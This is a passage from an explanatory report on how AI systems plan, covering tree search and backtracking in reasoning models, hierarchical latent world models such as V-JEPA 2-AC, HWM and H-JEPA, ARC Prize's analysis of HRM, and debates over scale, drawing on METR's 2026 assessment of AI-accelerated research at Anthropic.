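Using the familiarity measure in both training and testing added another 4 to 5 points over ordinary MCTS on mathematics, but only about 2 on factual questions. Search can only help when there is more than one sensible way to proceed, and the trees for mathematics had about four distinct first branches on average, compared with fewer than two for factual questions.

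The gains in mathematics may overstate the value of tree search. The search had no access to the correct answers, so it rewarded branches whose final answer agreed with the majority. The comparison does not include a majority vote over independent attempts, which would use the same information without a tree.

Training on search results has also helped these models much less than it helped AlphaZero. When answering without tree search, models trained with ordinary MCTS scored only about one point higher in mathematics than models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues add that DeepSeek had difficulty improving a model through repeated tree search.

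### Do long chains of thought already search?

A reasoning model can propose an approach, see that it fails and go back, within a single output. This is a kind of search with no separate program to organise it, and it may explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro matched classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. But the model has to keep track of which options it has already tried, and models in the 8-puzzle tests got stuck in loops.

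In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared searching within one chain of reasoning with making many separate attempts, using the same amount of computation for both. They trained very small models from scratch. One model learned from written records of a search, including dead ends. The other learned only from correct solutions, then produced many independent answers and was counted as successful if any was right.

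Independent attempts did better than a single chain with backtracking in CountDown, where a player combines four numbers to reach a target, but worse in hard Sudoku puzzles. The difference in problem size probably explains part of this. CountDown with four numbers has only 1,152 possible paths, so a few good guesses often include a correct one. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, and starting over loses all the progress made so far.

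The search records also differed in quality. The program that produced them solved 98% of the Sudokus but only 57% of the CountDown games, and the CountDown model learned to search in the same inefficient way. When Qin and colleagues left the last step of each search out of the records, so that the model had to work it out internally, the model did about as well as the independent attempts. Reinforcement learning then helped the backtracking models find better strategies than those in their records. The other models became more accurate on a single attempt but gained less from making many attempts.

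Larger models do not always backtrack at the right times. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions and raised it on arithmetic with altered rules, yet the models tended to overthink the factual questions and underthink the arithmetic. Irrelevant features of the wording influenced which approach they took. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that correct chains of thought contain fewer backtracks than incorrect ones. Harder questions probably cause both more backtracking and more errors, so this doesn't show that backtracking is harmful.

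Some of this search may not appear in the text a model writes. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before answering. In 32% of cases it favoured one answer and then switched to another, which improved its accuracy.

An external search can still beat a model that thinks at length. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) reports this for one type of problem, finding plausible explanations from common sense. In its tests, a search using models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, neither of which thinks before answering, did substantially better than a 120-billion-parameter thinking model with voting over several answers. The paper also notes that step-by-step search is hard to apply to thinking models because they tend to sketch the whole argument at once instead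 of producing separate steps.

No comparison from 2026 tests whether a leading reasoning model does better with an external tree search or with a longer chain of thought that uses the same amount of computation, so the main practical question remains open. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that FLARE made better use of a given number of tokens than beam search or short lookahead, but they did not test it against a model that could use those tokens to think. Mahila and Maurya fixed budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, but compared only two tree searches on small Llama models. For now, the case for an external search is strongest where a program can simulate and check each option with little computation, as with PDDL problems or code that has good tests.

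## Would learned world models or built-in hierarchy plan better?

A planner has to predict what its actions will do, but language models learn mainly to predict text. Some researchers therefore want to plan with a learned *world model*, a network that predicts how an environment will change, and to build the levels of a plan into the system. In 2026, adding a second level of planning raised a robot arm's success rate at moving a cup from 0% to 70%. But these planners predict only seconds ahead, and most of the success of a two-speed puzzle-solving network came from features other than its hierarchy.

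### Where high-level actions come from

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued in the late 2010s that long-term planning needs a conceptual breakthrough. In Martin Ford's interview *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL*, he says that AlphaZero looks 20 or 30 steps ahead. A person's smallest steps are signals to the muscles, and typing one paragraph takes tens of millions of them. Thirty such steps would cover a few milliseconds.

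People cope by planning hierarchically. In another interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell says they work at dozens of levels, from tiny movements of a steering wheel to raising children. He considers planning over long time scales the most important advance AI still needs.

Researchers already had formal accounts of high-level actions, including options, but Russell objected that AI systems could not invent such actions. He also told Ford that data would not solve the problem. Nobody has billions of examples of people building factories, and in his view breakthroughs of the kind needed here "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines".

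Language models have since weakened that argument. Human writing describes many high-level actions, so a model asked how to move house can list hiring a van, packing and cleaning without anyone programming those steps. Cursor's planners divided a whole database program into parts. The models learned much of this from bigger datasets, which Russell did not expect to help. His argument is stronger where people have no words for the useful intermediate steps, as when a hand grips a cup, or where nobody has worked out how to divide the problem.

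### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2022 he proposed a different design, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, explains how it works.

An encoder turns each image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that represents the scene. A predictor takes the latent state and an action and estimates the next latent state. Because the system never has to reproduce the image, it can track where a van is and ignore the reflections in its paint. If the encoder gave every image the same numbers, the predictions would always be correct but useless, so the training also forces the states to differ from one another.

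The system plans by encoding a picture of the goal and looking for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that encoding. In a version with several levels, the upper levels predict further ahead in less detail, and their predictions become subgoals for the levels below.

### How V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from researchers at Meta, describes a working system with a single level. Its encoder learned from 22 million videos and images. The researchers then trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, including failed attempts. Given the current image, the arm's position and an action, the predictor estimates the latent state a quarter of a second later. Each action is seven numbers: three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

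The system, V-JEPA 2-AC, chooses each action as follows:

1. It encodes a photograph of the goal, which a person supplies.
2. It draws 800 random actions and predicts the result of each.
3. It scores each action *a* by the distance ‖P(*a*; *s*, *z*) − *z*_goal‖₁. Here P is the predicted latent state, *s* is the arm's position, *z* is the current latent state, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.
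4. It keeps the best actions and draws new ones from a distribution with their average and spread.
5. After ten rounds, it carries out the average action, takes a new picture and starts again.

If the cup is to the right of the hand, for example, the first round includes movements in every direction. The best ones mostly go right, so the next round includes mostly rightward movements.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories absent from its training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The table compares its average success rates, in percent, with those of Octo, a robot model that learned by imitation.

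| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

The arm did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp. The set-ups must have differed in difficulty, so the success rates for different tasks are hard to compare.

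V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 cm. It could still pick up and place objects because the researchers gave it two pictures as subgoals, one of the hand grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. They also chose how long it worked towards each goal, with four steps for the first picture, ten for the second and four for the final goal.

Predicting latent states was much faster than generating video. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds per action, or nearly five minutes for the 18 steps. Cosmos, a video-generating model that the researchers adapted to the same robot, needed four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's design, but Cosmos could try only 80 actions per round in that time, which may also have hurt its results.

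### Adding a second level

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the hand-picked pictures with subgoals that the system generates. The system, HWM, adds a model that predicts the result of a whole series of movements at once. Another network compresses each series into a *macro-action*, which is four numbers for the robot arm. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal picture. The first state it predicts becomes the lower planner's subgoal, and both levels plan again after every step.

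The researchers compared one and two levels of planning on a real robot arm and in two simulations. In Push-T, the system pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in the maze tests it must navigate unfamiliar layouts. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: pick up a cup and place it | 0 | 70 |
| Robot arm: pick up a box and place it | 0 | 60 |
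| Robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55 | 78 |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17 | 61 |
| Maze, 5–8 squares to the goal | 100 | 100 |
| Maze, 9–12 squares | 84 | 95 |
| Maze, 13–16 squares | 44 | 83 |

This is good evidence for hierarchy, because the one-level arm planner used the same architecture and training data as HWM's lower level. On Push-T, making the one-level system bigger did not close the gap. The gains also grew with distance, as expected if hierarchy particularly helps with long tasks.

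The one-level arm planner fails like the tenant who always took the best-looking step, because fetching the cup can at first make the scene look less like the goal picture. HWM's own subgoals worked almost as well as the hand-picked pictures in the earlier tests (80% with the cup and 65% with the box), but HWM had about twice as much training data and the trials were different.

Prediction errors are also a problem. To look two seconds ahead, the lower level makes up to 16 predictions in a row, each based on the last, while the upper level makes one. The lower level was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper level beyond about one and a half.

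HWM's lead over robot models that take instructions in words was less clear. One of them, π0.5-DROID, succeeded 68% of the time with the cup and 36% with the box. HWM used about 1/77 as much training data, but it was given its goal as a picture, which specifies a goal more exactly than a sentence does.

HWM partly addresses Russell's question, since it learned its macro-actions without people specifying them. But people fixed the number of levels, and in training the boundaries between macro-actions fell at random or regular intervals. For the arm, the upper level was trained on clips of at most four seconds.

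### Giving each level its own representation

HWM uses the same latent states at both levels. H-JEPA, from the paper LeCun co-wrote, learns separate states for each level, which are more abstract at higher levels, and each step covers twice as much time as a step on the level below. Zhang and colleagues tested it in a maze where the planner controls a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The planner succeeded 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. It also used less computation with three levels than with one.

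The upper levels kept the ant's position but lost the exact pose of its legs. This makes progress easier to judge, because the goal is a place and doesn't depend on the pose. When Zhang and colleagues used the more abstract states only to measure distance to the goal, without planning on the upper levels, the best result was 31%. A three-level planner with HWM's shared states succeeded a little more than half as often as H-JEPA. Dividing the task in time and using more abstract states therefore both seem to matter in this maze.

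Other tests were less favourable. On Push-T, three levels did badly, probably because many of the training recordings were too short for them. Separate states made little difference on Push-T or in a simple four-room maze. Zhang and colleagues also tested H-JEPA on recordings of real robots, measuring only how closely the planned movements matched an expert's. Two levels matched the expert more closely than one, but nobody has yet used H-JEPA to control a physical robot.

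On recordings of real robots, H-JEPA stopped representing the robot when the room changed from clip to clip. It represents whatever it can predict well, and the room was the easiest thing to predict within a clip. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training it to work out which action had led from one state to the next.

### Dreamer 4: practising in a learned simulator

An agent can also use a world model to practise before it acts. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that first learns to simulate Minecraft from recorded play. It then improves by reinforcement learning inside that simulation, without playing the real game.

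The test was to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). A player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools before digging for diamonds. An earlier version of Dreamer learned to do this by playing the real game. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn this from recordings alone, and it substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data.

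Dreamer 4 did better than agents that only imitated the recordings, so the practice itself helped. Among these imitators, one built on the world model's representations did better than one built on Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model. This is some evidence that learning to predict an environment teaches a system things that general training does not.

Dreamer 4's being first to find a diamond does not show that it can find one reliably. Its simulator also considers at most 192 frames at a time, which cover only seconds of play. The agent probably learned the 20-minute task in short pieces, and finding a diamond does not show that it could work out the order of those pieces in an unfamiliar game.

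### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The systems above use hierarchy to divide up a search. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, instead built hierarchy into a network that solves a puzzle without writing out its reasoning. Their *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM, repeatedly runs two modules, a fast one that handles details and a slow one that is supposed to do the abstract planning. An outer loop feeds the result back into the network, which each time either stops or refines its answer.

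HRM has only 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle. Wang and colleagues reported almost perfect results on hard Sudokus and large mazes, where language models of the time failed completely even with a chain of thought. They also reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

The organisation behind that test investigated the claim in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

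- **The two-speed design.** An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of HRM, without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.
- **The outer loop.** Allowing one round of refinement added 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refining during training.
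- **The training puzzles.** HRM trained on the example pairs of the same puzzles that it would later face, though not on their answers. With only those puzzles and none of the other 560, it still scored 31%.
- **Altered copies.** Training on rotated, flipped and recoloured versions of each puzzle helped a great deal, but 300 versions worked nearly as well as the original 1,000.

HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code and is not given the example pairs when it answers, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training data. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that showing the examples had worked well on larger datasets, but that codes worked much better with so few puzzles. ARC Prize did not test this claim, which supports the use of codes but does not address the finding about the two-speed design.

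Later work supports the same conclusion. The Tiny Recursive Model is a single network with 7 million parameters and no separate fast and slow modules. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. It also depends on puzzle codes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that replacing the correct code with a blank or random one reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

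ARC Prize did not repeat its experiments on Sudoku or mazes, where a hierarchy might matter more. But *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that other networks that reuse their layers also corrected their answers step by step on grid puzzles, while an ordinary transformer did not improve. Repeated computation therefore probably explains more of HRM's success than the division into fast and slow modules. HRM's hierarchy also differs from HWM's, where the upper level produces subgoals that shorten the lower level's search.

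### From seconds to weeks

To plan a week's work starting from quarter-second steps, a system like H-JEPA would have to double its step length about 21 times. Zhang and colleagues tried at most four levels. Bigger jumps between levels would reduce the number of levels needed, but each level would still have to learn from recordings longer than its own steps. On Push-T, the four-level system could use only 14% as many training examples as the one-level system. A level that plans in weeks would need records of many long projects, including what people did and the results. Russell said of factories that such records hardly exist. Logs of programming agents' long runs might eventually provide some for software.

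Goals are also harder to specify outside a laboratory. A photograph can show where a cup should end up, but not that a booking website handles the change to summer time correctly. Zhang and colleagues leave goals stated in words to future work.

Choosing abstractions by how predictable they are may also fail on open-ended projects. An ant's position is easier to predict than its leg movements, and it matters more for reaching the goal. In a year-long research project, the most predictable facts may be that the laboratory and its staff will still be there, while the plan depends on whether an uncertain experiment works.

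None of these studies tested a hierarchical world model and a language-model agent on the same long project. The evidence favors world models for short physical tasks, where the useful steps are hard to put into words. Language models wrote all the million-line programs described in earlier sections, but people or scaffolds supplied much of the hierarchy.

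## Has progress come from larger models, from training methods or from more time to think?

All three have helped, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed. Controlled experiments show that better training and more thinking time can each greatly improve a model of fixed size. Successive commercial models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one change. In November 2026, METR concluded that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

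### Four meanings of "scale"

People who say that AI improves with scale may mean any of four quantities:

- *Model size* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.
- *Pre-training compute* is the computation a model uses while learning to predict text. It is roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text.
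- *Reinforcement-learning compute* is the computation spent on generating attempts at tasks, scoring them and adjusting the model.
- *Test-time compute* is the computation spent on the task itself, roughly 2 × *N* operations for each token the model reads or writes.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. A model half that size, trained on twice as much text, takes the same number. But the smaller model costs half as much to run, so it can write twice as much reasoning for the same money. A company can therefore increase the other three quantities without making its model larger.

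### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Several experiments described earlier changed one of these quantities, or the training method, while keeping most other things the same.

| What the researchers changed | What they kept the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search during play, from none to 400 simulations per move | AlphaZero's network | The Elo rating rose from 1777 to 2470 |
| Reinforcement learning, from none to GRPO | A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | Success on ALFWorld rose from 14% to 85% |
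| The order and length of the training problems | A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the amount of computation | A curriculum led to 9.8% success on five-problem chains, and the alternatives to at most 3.9% |
| Model size | The model family and the task | Larger Qwen and Gemma models kept a running total correctly for many more turns |

The third comparison is the clearest evidence that training methods matter independently of the amount of compute. The effect of model size is harder to isolate. If two models learn from the same text, the larger one also uses more pre-training compute, so its advantage could come from its size or from the extra compute. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write longer answers, which increases test-time compute.

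Comparing successive commercial models is much less informative. GPT-5 solved about ten times as many of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks as GPT-4.1. Neither had tools, so tool use during the test cannot explain the difference. But the two models may differ in size, training text and reinforcement learning, and GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI has not published enough to show how much each of these contributed.

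Even with full disclosure, it might not be possible to assign each cause a meaningful percentage of the progress, because the causes reinforce one another. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of planning problems. It solves 15% with more thinking time, 20% with reinforcement learning, and 60% with both. More thinking time then adds 5 points without reinforcement learning and 40 points with it. Something similar probably happened in real systems, since models learned to use a long chain of thought well largely through reinforcement learning.

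### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Richard Sutton, who helped introduce options, is often cited in support of scale. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. In chess, researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but deep search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, search and learning from self-play won about 20 years later. Sutton sees the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

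Sutton names both learning and search as methods that keep improving with more computation, so his essay does not set one against the other. He opposes building in people's own ideas about how to solve a problem, which he says helps at first and then holds progress back. He does not claim that larger models are enough.

This is a reason to doubt hand-written HTN methods and scaffolds with fixed roles. It is a weaker objection to hierarchy that a system learns for itself, like HWM's macro-actions. Language models fit Sutton's argument only partly. They use a general learning method and enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from human writing, and Sutton wants agents that can make discoveries rather than contain what people have already discovered.

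Sutton's argument is also about the long run. It depends on computation becoming exponentially cheaper, which takes longer than a typical research project, so a hand-built scaffold may be the best choice for several years even if he is right.

### Marcus's case for tools and scaffolds

After METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus wrote that much of the recent progress had probably come from "symbolic tools (like code interpreters, verification, and harnesses)" rather than from larger models. He considers this a success for *neurosymbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs.

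Scaffolds matter, but they seem to explain only part of the progress. On Terminal-Bench, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.3-Codex in the same scaffold raised the score more than twice as much as moving GPT-5.3-Codex from that scaffold to its best one. The gains in Corrêa and colleagues' tests are also hard to attribute to scaffolds, because the models had no tools.

Marcus's explanation is more convincing if it includes tools used in training. A program that checks a proof or runs a test can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, and the model may then do better even without tools. This is why he expects these techniques to work best in programming and mathematics. On this account, symbolic programs and large-scale training both contributed to the progress.

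Scaffolds improve results partly by using more test-time compute. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 used almost ten times as many input tokens with its best scaffold as with the reference scaffold. A fair comparison of the two designs would give both the same number of tokens.

### What more training and thinking cost

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a school mathematics competition. One showed accuracy rising with reinforcement-learning compute, and the other showed it rising with test-time compute. Both trends were roughly straight lines when compute was plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

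A steady gain on such a chart soon requires far more compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, gaining 30 points takes 100 times as much compute as at the start, and gaining 45 takes 1,000 times as much.

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agent failure, concluded from these charts that the reinforcement-learning curve was only about half as steep as the test-time curve. At that ratio, an improvement that takes 100 times as much thinking would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord argues that reinforcement learning has helped mainly by letting models use longer chains of thought. Developers can spread the cost of training over every later use of the model, but a user pays for longer thinking on every task. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

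The charts describe one early reasoning model on one mathematics exam, so they are weak evidence about long plans. Better training methods could also make the curve steeper. Motwani and colleagues' curriculum, for example, greatly improved results without using more compute. Ord's argument is more persuasive about the compute needed to scale up the same method than about progress as a whole.

A related argument is that reinforcement learning gave AI a temporary boost. Suppose reinforcement learning initially uses 1 unit of computation in a training budget of 100. A company can increase that amount a hundredfold by raising the total budget to 199 units. Another tenfold increase would raise the total to 1,099, more than five times as much. Training budgets have grown roughly three- to fourfold a year, so at that rate the second increase would take well over a year.

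This could explain why METR's time horizons started to grow faster in 2024. It also implies that growth should slow down as reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, perhaps returning to a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown was not evident by November 2026, when press accounts reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, only slightly slower than the pace METR had measured since 2024.

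### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on far more internal data than outsiders usually see. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

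METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their previous rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on AECI, the company's own version of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR thinks most of the acceleration now comes from researchers' use of AI, and tentatively puts AI's share at about 80%.

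This finding concerns the change in pace. If training compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, that growth could not explain why progress sped up. But it could still account for much of the progress in both periods, and progress might slow sharply if compute stopped growing.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains what it would take to double the pace. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and a "compute multiplier", which measures how efficiently the company's methods use that compute. On a logarithmic scale, their growth rates add.

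If training compute originally supplied a share *s* of total growth and keeps growing at the same rate, the multiplier must grow (2 − *s*)/(1 − *s*) times as fast as before to double total growth. That is 2.5 times as fast if *s* is one third and 3 times if *s* is one half. Cotra also gives a range of about 2.5 to 3.

Improving methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra adds that easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the necessary increase in labour may now be about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of twelvefold, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

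Experiment compute is the main gap in the case for AI's share. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

In this model, making progress 2.7 times as fast takes about six times the labour if compute stays the same, but only 2.7 times the labour if compute also increases 2.7 times. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. His argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, so it depends on how much the company actually increased its experiments. If he is right, compute for experiments played a large part in the acceleration, even though METR ruled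 out training compute.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

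Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, or see which methods improved. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it probably did not just confirm its own expectations.

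The assessment is at best indirect evidence about planning. An index of well-specified tasks can rise quickly because models write better code or make fewer slips, even if they don't choose subgoals any better.

### What to expect by late 2028

The explanations lead to very different forecasts. If the 50% time horizon is now one working week, in two years it will reach about 100 working weeks if it doubles every 3.6 months, but only about 11 if it doubles every seven months.

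Some researchers expect continued training on longer tasks to solve most of the long-term planning problem. In 2025, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that reinforcement learning could produce expert performance "given the right feedback loop". He also expected software agents to be doing real work by the end of that year, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of almost five hours largely supports that prediction. If this view is right, the horizon should stay near the faster path, and models should also improve on projects longer than any in their training. It would count against this view if, even with much more reinforcement learning, the gains shrank quickly beyond the trained length, as they did for Motwani and colleagues' small model.

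If Ord is right about costs, either growth should move towards the slower path or each completed task should cost much more. Two more years of doubling every four months at a steady price per task would be hard to reconcile with his argument.

Cotra notes that naively extrapolating the compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, which would put AI planning far above both paths. METR found no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but has little confidence in that finding. The case for compounding would be much weaker if Anthropic's models returned to their old rate of improvement while its researchers relied increasingly on AI.

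If Marcus is right, models will keep improving at programming and mathematics, but their plans will be unreliable wherever no program can check the work. He guessed that Mythos would complete fewer than 20% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on online work. The strongest evidence against him would be a model that plans well on work that no program can check. METR's task of designing new tests for AI systems is a good example of such work, since people have to judge whether a design is useful.

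Sutton's essay implies that learned ways of dividing a task will eventually overtake hand-written planners and workers, though it gives no date. Researchers could test this by giving both approaches the same model and the same compute. If the hand-written division kept its lead through several generations of models, that would count against this prediction, although two years may be too short to settle a claim about the long run.
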